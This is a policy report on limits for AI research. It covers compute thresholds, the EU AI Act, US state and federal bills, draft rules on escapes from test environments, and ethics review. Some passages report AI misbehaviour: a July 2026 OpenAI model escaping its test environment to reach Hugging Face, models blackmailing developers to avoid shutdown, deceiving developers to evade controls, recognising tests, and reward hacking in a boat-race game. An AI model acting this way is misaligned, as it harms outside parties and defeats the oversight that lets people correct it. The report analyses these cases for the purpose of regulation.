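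The 14-day rule now holds back research. The Nuffield Council says that laboratories destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law rather than any technical obstacle. Britain has still kept the rule in the ten years since the 2016 experiments. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) credits the rule's success to its clarity and stability, and to the public trust these produced. Licensing must have helped too, since a British laboratory that ignored the limit would risk losing its permission to do any embryo research.

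Scientists therefore probably accepted the rule because it barely restricted their work at first, and its clarity helps to explain why it survived once it began to restrict them. The years in between also helped. By 2016 the HFEA had long experience of licensing, and many other countries had adopted the same number, so the limit had itself become entrenched, in Collingridge's sense. An AI limit may not have 25 years to become entrenched before it begins to restrict research.

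#### Whether revising it would be a failure

An opponent of extending the limit can point out that embryos develop exactly as they did in 1984, and that scientists have only learned to keep them alive longer. If a limit is moved whenever someone reaches it, it does not restrict research. This objection would be decisive if the new capability were the only reason to revise the limit.

Supporters of the 28-day proposal also cite the neural tube, which develops into the central nervous system. It visibly closes at around 28 days, before neurons and sensation arise, according to an article summarised in Briefly's *Human embryo research*. Legislators might reasonably prefer this marker to the primitive streak if they care most about whether an embryo can feel anything, but they have no reason to move the line if their concern is when an individual begins.

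The British process looks like a success so far, even though the limit has not changed. The regulator made its case openly, ministers declined, and laboratories kept to the old rule while the argument continued. The international change of 2021 is harder to defend. A committee's judgement replaced a number that anyone could check, and Warnock had argued for a number because it could be checked.

### When the wording no longer fits the purpose

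In the 14-day limit on embryo research, the number has held up better than the word "embryo". Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that mimic an early embryo, and the Nuffield Council says that research on them falls outside the existing British rules. Calling them embryos could halt the research, as the Council reports a similar legal interpretation has effectively done in Australia. It recommends that the law treat the models as a separate category, ban their implantation for reproduction, and let a regulator try out more flexible oversight of other work with them.

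*The Governance Misspecification Problem* explains how legal rules can fail to serve their purpose. A rule's purpose is often hard to measure, so drafters use a proxy, a term or number that stands in for it. The rule is misspecified when the proxy fails to serve the purpose. The article borrows this idea from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to score more by driving in tight circles and collecting bonuses, and it never finished the race.

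A proxy can cover too little or too much. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the treaty did not forbid. The two countries agreed on better wording in 1979. The American copyright law of 1998 covered too much. One of its drafters said it was aimed at "black boxes", physical devices for decoding pirated material. The devices never became common, but courts applied the law to free software and even to links to websites that offered it, which raised questions about free speech that Congress had not foreseen.

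Proxies are still often worth using. The article cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison of a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to drive safely. The speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers can follow it and police can enforce it consistently. As remedies, the article suggests using few proxies, reviewing and updating them often, and stating the purpose in the rule itself.

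A statement of purpose helps only if the text leaves room for interpretation. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home copying of music, written for the digital tape recorders it expected to become common. The law's definition of a recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not cover the player, although the judges recognised that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". The definition was too explicit to reinterpret in light of the law's purpose, so Congress would have had to amend it.

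#### Computing-power thresholds

The most prominent proxy in AI law is the number of operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and extra duties then apply. An American executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

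Engineers can estimate the figure with a simple formula. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in the model and each fragment of text it processes:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × text fragments

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just over the European threshold, and the developer knows it before spending any money on training.

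The threshold goes out of date as methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could build an equally capable model with 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. To keep covering such models, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to about an eighth of its original level.

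But computing also gets cheaper over the same three years, so many more companies would train models above 10²⁵ operations, and most of those models would not be among the most capable. A regulator who wanted to watch only frontier models would have to raise the threshold. The choice between raising and lowering it therefore depends on whether it is meant to catch models at a fixed level of danger or the current leaders, and a later regulator cannot tell from the number alone which the drafters intended.

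This is also why the 14-day rule could stay the same for so long. A fixed number works well if its relation to the limit's purpose is also fixed. Human embryos reach the same stage on day 14 as they did in 1984, but training with 10²⁵ operations produces a more capable model every year.

Developers can also deliberately avoid the threshold. *Beyond the Threshold* cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, as evidence that clever algorithms can substitute for computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* warns that companies might move training to countries with laxer rules, or prefer efficient models that are less transparent. It adds that bias, disinformation and many other harms come from models far below the frontier, so a small model in a sensitive job may do more damage than a large one in a laboratory.

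These criticisms are strongest against a threshold that decides by itself what developers may do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes a more modest threshold, which triggers reports, capability tests and incident monitoring. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer loses some time on tests, whereas a ban would deprive the public of the model's benefits. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that any threshold will become obsolete and wants quick, regular updates to be a core part of the design. It still prefers thresholds based on computing power, combined with other measures, to those based on the developer's size or type, because computing power is clear and easy to verify.

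A threshold seems right for a first filter, but the supervisor also needs a way to find dangerous models that fall below it. The supervisor could test a random sample of models below the threshold every year. If several had the capability that worried the drafters, the supervisor would know that the threshold was too high before an accident revealed it.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, and to make sure that these were operational and robustly enforced. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates.

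The letter calling for AI red lines does not propose specific ones, as Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* points out, though news reports gave the impression that the signatories had settled on a list. *Global Call for Binding AI Red Lines by 2026* mentions bans on giving AI direct control of nuclear arsenals, on lethal autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance. Inside Telecom's *AI Governance Solutions for a Safer Future* adds a ban on systems that evade human shutdown. These are candidates that governments might adopt.

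Autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the control of nuclear weapons are uses of AI, and a government could obey a ban on them by changing what its own army and police do. Evading shutdown is a behaviour that no company wants from its models, so a ban would achieve little unless it required companies to take specific precautions. A ban on mass surveillance needs to define "mass" with a number or a description of the people observed, since a government is unlikely to admit that its own programme qualifies.

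Leaving out the list probably made it easier to collect signatures, since people who disagree about autonomous weapons can still agree that some red lines should exist. The omission also left the hardest work to governments, who had 15 months to choose the prohibitions, define them and agree on enforcement. The 1995 laser protocol took longer, though it covered only one type of weapon.

By late November 2026 governments showed no sign of meeting the Global Call's deadline. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Geneva conference had just put off even the question of autonomous weapons until 2028, although nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 24 November, Euronews'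 *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he had asked countries for a framework on AI risks within a year, which sets a new deadline about 11 months after the Global Call's.

The call may still have helped to spread the idea. In September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to agree on red lines. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) says he also wanted independent verification of AI safety and planned to write to the companies himself. He did name particular behaviours, saying that AI that "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

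### Turning an appeal into a rule

Türk's sentence comes from a speech, not a draft law, but it is a useful starting point because a legislator might well copy it. As a rule, it would forbid anyone from building AI powerful enough to escape its testing environment. An inspector could not apply this rule because it does not specify who is responsible or what counts as an escape. It also treats escape as a measure of power, although escape depends partly on how well the environment is built, so the rule could cover a fairly weak model and miss a strong one.

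It helps to start with the harm. When a model leaves its test environment, it may damage computers whose owners never agreed to take part. A company can control the environment more easily than it can control the model's power, so the rule should be about the environment. One possible version is this:

1. **Purpose.** The purpose of this rule is to protect people outside a test from the model under test.
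2. **Who must obey.** The rule binds every company that tests a model able to run commands on a computer, and every contractor that carries out such tests.
3. **What they may not do.** Before each test, the company must list the computers that the model may contact, state what it may do on each, and obtain the owners' consent. The company may not let the model contact any other computer, or do anything else on a listed one, whether directly or through a person or another program.
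4. **What counts as evidence.** A single contact or action outside the list is a breach, whatever the model's instructions were. The company must record the model's network traffic and commands on equipment that the model cannot alter, and keep the records for five years. A missing record is also a breach.
5. **Review.** The supervisor must review the rule every 12 months, and within 60 days of any escape that it failed to cover. The supervisor may update technical terms, but only the legislature may change the purpose.

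Stanciuc recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the rule, the model's first contact with an unlisted computer would have been a breach, and nobody would have had to decide whether the model was too powerful or what it intended. A company can still study escapes by setting up its own decoy computers and listing them.

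Stating what the model may do on each listed computer rules out harmful actions that the list alone would allow. For example, if the list included a public software library so that the model could download programs, the model could, while contacting only listed computers, also upload a harmful program for others to install.

The rule will sometimes catch harmless events. For instance, if the model starts a routine software update, the update might contact its manufacturer from inside the test environment. The company can avoid this by listing the manufacturer's computer, but lists that grow to thousands of entries will stop protecting anyone. The reviewer should therefore check the length of the lists as well as the number of breaches.

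Another choice is what developers must prove, and when. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, says developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. The draft asks for less, requiring the company to prove afterwards, from its records, that the model did not escape. Companies can already do this, but probably no one can prove that future models will never escape.

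Blackmail needs a separate rule, because a network record does not show it. Somebody has to read the model's messages to decide whether they contain a threat. If a threat during a test were a breach, companies would have a reason not to look for one. A better rule would forbid a company to deploy a model, even internally, until it has shown that the model makes such threats in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of a test designed by the supervisor. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a single threat, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Those runs prove little if the model recognises the test, so the supervisor would have to keep the scenarios secret and replace them at every review.

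## Giving the limit legal force

The draft rule on escapes from test environments binds nobody until someone with authority adopts it. A research funder could put it in a grant contract, a legislature could enact it as a statute, and states could write it into a treaty. The choice of instrument determines who can enforce the limit, against whom, and how early in a model's life they can act.

### Five legal forms

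A funding condition is the weakest way to give the limit legal force, because the funder enforces it by withholding money and it binds only those who want the money. In 2001, for example, President Bush limited federal funding for stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Privately funded laboratories could still work with new lines, and in 2004 California's voters approved three billion dollars of state money for the field. A similar condition would affect AI research at universities but would have little effect on a frontier company, which pays for its own research, unless the government also wrote the condition into its purchasing contracts.

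Under a transparency duty, a company must publish how it manages risks and must report incidents. A regulator or attorney general can penalise it for failing to disclose or for making false statements, but the company largely decides what to promise. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sees a consensus emerging around transparency duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models, a much stronger measure.

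A ban on a use of AI applies to anyone who might use a system that way, including an employer or police force that bought it from someone else. Regulators and courts enforce the ban, usually after the harm has occurred.

Licensing prohibits an activity by default until a regulator approves it, so the regulator can punish a company simply for acting without permission. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three American models. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The drug regulator follows a medicine from the laboratory to monitoring after sale. The nuclear regulator requires one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. For AI, a permit to build would cover training, and a permit to operate would cover only what happens afterwards.

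A government can also license the company instead of the model. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring any AI company worth a billion dollars or more to get a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear which companies would need a charter.

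A treaty has the widest reach, but it binds states rather than companies, so it is the strongest form of limit only if its members enforce it at home. Each state has to pass its own law before an inspector can visit a laboratory, and if a state does not, the others can usually only protest or retaliate.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines several of these forms and is the fullest example of early limits in force. It applies directly in every member state and binds companies elsewhere that supply AI to the European market. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons.

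As adopted in 2024, the Act prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty
- scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly as a result
- predicting from a person's profile or personality alone that they will commit a crime
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images
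- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people

These prohibitions have applied since February 2025. National authorities enforce them with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

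The invented example of lie reading shows how much the wording matters. The police could use it under the Act, which lists polygraphs and similar tools for police and border authorities as high-risk systems, subject to duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. An employer who used it in job interviews might break the ban on inferring emotions, but only if lying counts as an emotion, which the employer's lawyers would surely dispute.

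#### Where the research exemption ends

The Act does not apply to systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing or development of any system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This second exemption covers commercial laboratories as well as universities, but it ends earlier if the developer tests the system in real-world conditions. A company could therefore test lie reading on volunteers in its own laboratory without coming under the Act, but not on travellers at an airport.

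Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use, so a company can't avoid the Act merely by having no customers. The law is less clear for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to design its successor could argue that it met both conditions. Recursive self-improvement could then advance considerably before European law applied in full.

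#### Late rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, which worked for software that sorts job applications but not for a model that can write poems and computer code. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the negotiators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers have had to document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

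The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. Since engineers can calculate the number of operations in advance, the Commission may hear of a model before training ends. But it can't refuse permission, because the Act doesn't require any.

The Commission alone enforces these duties, and its main powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, using the provider's interface or the source code. It can require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider for breaches up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers are strong when a model runs on the company's own computers but much weaker once its weights are public.

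### State law in the United States

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which EU law does not clearly require.

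The company writes its own framework, but it breaks the law if it does not follow it. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company continues work past a capability threshold at which it promised to stop, but not if it never made that promise. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the European maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models would be $300 million.

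The law's definitions narrow it further. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, explains that both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" under these laws must involve actual harm, although a model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also qualify. An escape like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's computers, might therefore not count if it injured nobody and involved no such deception.

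The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely resembles California's law. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*. The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 in May, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for young firms with few lawyers. But the bill applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so his better argument is that differences between states undermine the common standard that companies want. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab thought the requirements modest for a technology that its own developers can't reliably predict.

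None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. They give the public and the state information, which a supervisor would need, but they set an early limit only if the developer writes one into its framework.

### Federal proposals

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House accord that six technology leaders signed in September is also voluntary.

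By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act two weeks earlier, followed by a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison for the newsletter Transformer, finds a similar structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

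| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Yes, through a licence | No licence, but models must meet government standards | No |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| Reach into training | The licence applies at release | Bounds on the growth of capabilities or on inputs to development | No binding federal safety standards |
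| Power to stop a model | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders | Yes |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a drug regulator's approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models, which suggests that developers do not treat the voluntary framework as entirely optional. A licence at release would not cover the months before release when a company uses the model internally.

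The SAFE AI Act would cover that period, because government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That power would give legal force to something close to the Rome Declaration's clause on recursive self-improvement. It would also let a supervisor slow development without a moratorium, although a very low limit on growth would be hard to distinguish from one.

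The draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but companies would have no detailed standards to follow beforehand. A legislature that expects such a gap could write a few simple limits into the statute that apply from the first day.

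The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly opinion on state law has moved. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes an earlier draft of the act, which would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies build models, but not state rules on how people use them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan's revised version would override only weaker state laws and keep those that protect people more. The other two proposals would also let states go further.

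#### Powers that might miss their target

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July with Representative Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. Defying an emergency order would cost 20 million dollars a day, a fifth of the earnings of a company that makes 100 million dollars a day. Unlike California's single fines, the penalty would grow with each day of delay.

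Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The break-in started inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid punishing companies for finding dangerous behaviour in tests, which is sensible. They could have kept that protection and still covered any incident that affects a computer outside the test.

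Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler propose a narrower review in their American AI Security Act. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would give it to the National Security Agency for 30 days, which the agency could extend by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A supervisor without enough staff would approve models by default. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, an understaffed supervisor could impose a moratorium that nobody had voted for.

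Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation on 30 November that would apply earlier than any licence required for release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Other work would continue during the wait. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing development isn't enough and called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

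#### Prospects

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Trump considered existing powers adequate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) adds that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but considers their scope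 and timing uncertain. For now, US developers have to plan around the state laws.

### Why research gets more protection than use

When an employer rejects an applicant because of a lie-reading score, the decision affects an identifiable person, who can go to court. A researcher who publishes a method for reading lies is primarily communicating an idea, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it later.

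Mark and Scher examine how two policies would fare under this doctrine. One would classify dangerous AI research as secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear weapons research. The other would require government approval before a company trains or releases a model.

#### Secrecy for research

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional. In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Classification alone did not prevent a newspaper from printing the study, and the government lost because it could not show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

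The government had more success in 1979, when a district judge stopped the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that freedom of speech did not cover information that could end all speech. Another publication then printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

The government could point to the effects of nuclear weapons. In September 2025, Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. The escapes of 2026 give the government more evidence, but only of what particular models did. It would still have to connect a particular paper to an imminent catastrophe. An early limit on publication has the most trouble meeting this test because it is meant to apply before anyone has seen the danger.

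#### Approval for models

Licensing is easier to defend. Courts call it an administrative prior restraint when it affects speech, and they accept it if the law contains four safeguards:

1. The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
2. The agency decides promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has the burden of justifying a refusal.

Some proposals in Congress already fit parts of this list. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill has a deadline, and Reuters reported that Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. The burden of proof is a harder question. The IDAIS statement would place it on developers, and Mark and Scher also want companies to show that a model is safe. A workable compromise might require the company to supply the evidence and the agency to give reasons a judge can check if it finds that evidence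 insufficient.

The safeguards matter only if the First Amendment protects the model, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, an academic who challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. The courts accepted that source code could communicate ideas to other people, but the appeals court treated the version meant only for machines differently. A trained model's weights are billions of numbers, which look much more like the machine version. The case is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, as an extension of those people's own speech.

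If approval does restrict speech, the legal standard depends largely on what the safety tests measure. Testing whether a model copies itself to another computer has little to do with the content of any message, but testing whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon depends entirely on content. For the second kind of test, the government would have to meet the stricter standard, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think it could. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more receptive to arguments about biological weapons than to the more abstract worry that people could lose control of AI.

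#### What this means for a moratorium

Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on development comes dangerously close to a classic prior restraint, if the First Amendment protects AI at all. That seems right for a ban on discussing or publishing a line of research, but less convincing for a ban on training runs above some number of operations. The second ban would restrict what a company does with a data centre and leave its engineers free to publish what they know. Mark and Scher's own argument that weights are not speech supports this reading. A halt to training may therefore be easier to defend under American law than a much smaller limit on scientific papers.

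Administrative law is the more immediate obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system needs a new statute, so Trump's view that existing powers are adequate can hardly apply to licensing. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, and the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act draft suggests that new legislation alone does not solve this problem.

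#### Academic freedom in Europe

European law protects research directly, not only as speech. Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom must be respected. The charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. In 2020 the EU's highest court cited Article 13 in ruling against a Hungarian law that had forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest. The AI Act's recitals give respect for freedom of science as a reason for exempting research.

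A legislature may limit the right by law if the limit serves a recognised public interest, is proportionate and leaves the essence of the freedom intact. Uncertainty about risks weakens the government's case less than it does in the American cases. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld restrictions on genetic engineering, although they affected researchers and the long-term risks were unsettled. The court held that the legislature had a special duty of care because knowledge was incomplete.

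A European legislature could therefore probably justify a narrow research ban with weaker evidence than an American court would require for a publication ban. Metzinger's proposed ban on research that risks creating conscious AI could still be hard to defend as proportionate, because it would also cover researchers who aren't trying to create it. A court would ask why the legislature had not chosen a less restrictive licensing system, under which a committee could approve safe projects.

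### The international position

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the treaty must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report to one another on their compliance. The treaty creates no international inspector to check the reports and no body that can fine companies. Like the AI Act, it treats research differently from use. It does not cover research on systems that are not yet available unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States can also exempt activities that protect national security.

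The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can issue binding rules, so the panel resembles the coordinating committee that Metzinger favoured.

The United States objects to anything much stronger. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that his country rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. This objection leaves room for states to agree on a common limit that each enforces at home. But at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the United States proposed only optional guidelines, so it may not support a common limit even without an international regulator. According to CSIS, international meetings on AI have also moved from safety and governance towards national sovereignty, investment and the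 adoption of AI.

Governments are therefore more likely to meet António Guterres's November 2026 request for a framework on AI risks within a year if they begin with limits that several of them already enforce. They could agree on a definition of a serious incident and a duty to tell each other about one, while each kept its own penalties. The Chinese government already requires ethics review of some AI research, and American states and the EU require incident reports, so each would be extending a duty it already administers. Supervisors in one country would then learn of serious incidents involving models in another, without the agreement stopping any company from training a model.

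## Reviewing research projects before they begin

Most of the laws described so far apply once a company has a model to test, use or sell. Research review happens earlier, when a project is still a plan and easy to change. In Collingridge's terms, this is when a technology is easiest to control but least understood, so a committee's main difficulty is judging what the project might lead to. A supervisor also learns from an application that somebody is trying to build a capability, possibly years before anyone can use it.

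### How a review works

Universities already have a procedure for research on people. In the United States the committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). The system grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Suppose a university team wants to work on lie reading and plans to record volunteers telling truths and lies. The review would go roughly like this:

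1. **Application.** The team describes the study, what the volunteers will do and everything they will see, including the consent form.
2. **Reading.** The application goes to a board of at least five people, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the university. If the full board meets to discuss it, a majority must attend, including a non-scientist.
3. **Decision.** The board approves the study, returns it with comments or, rarely, rejects it. It might tell the team to delete the recordings after a year.
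4. **Refusal.** Without approval, the team may not collect data or spend grant money on paying volunteers.
5. **Changes.** The team must apply again if it changes the design, and the approval expires after a fixed period, such as three years.

This procedure should protect the volunteers well. But the board would not consider how a secret police force might use the finished model, and under American rules it is not supposed to.

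### Why ordinary boards leave out harm to society

The federal regulation on human research, known as the Common Rule, says a review board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". *Ethics & Society Review*, a Stanford University web page about its alternative review process, notes that most people read this as an instruction to ignore risks to society. The page acknowledges some reason for the restriction, since almost any action could eventually harm somebody, and a board that had to consider every remote effect could object to almost any study.

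Many AI projects never reach a review board. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that the Common Rule covers research about people, and that boards such as Stanford's consider a study of an algorithm to be outside it. A team that trained a lie-detection model on interviews already available online might therefore need no approval. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, finds that machine learning projects usually get a review if they involve human subjects or people who label data, but that reviewers rarely consider the wider effects on society. American universities have committees that review some kinds of research for dangers to outsiders, such as recombinant DNA experiments, but AI research has no equivalent.

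British universities' policies often mention environmental harm, but *Pushing the Limits* (2026) reports that they do not specify how much harm makes a review necessary. A computing project that uses a great deal of energy may therefore go ahead without a review.

A funder can reach more projects than an ethics board because it sees every application for money. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, every proposal considered for funding went through an ethics procedure. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants first completed a checklist. Two or more outside experts then screened the proposals that needed it, and serious cases received a fuller assessment. But applicants had to describe an ethical issue in detail only if they had declared it on the checklist.

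Researchers have little reason to tell a funder about the harm their project might do. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria tend to cover public benefit but include little about harm. Applicants write to fit those criteria, and *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists think about unintended consequences, says applicants mostly use impact statements to advertise their projects.

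### The Stanford experiment

In 2020 a group at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review to consider what the institutional review board (IRB) leaves out. Most AI researchers at the university did not need IRB approval but were often looking for funding, so the founders tied the review to funding. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which awards research grants, agreed to release a grant only after the applicants had completed the review.

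Applicants submit a statement of at least one page with their proposal. The statement covers risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other parts of the world. It also sets out principles for reducing those risks and explains how the research design applies them. The founders added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

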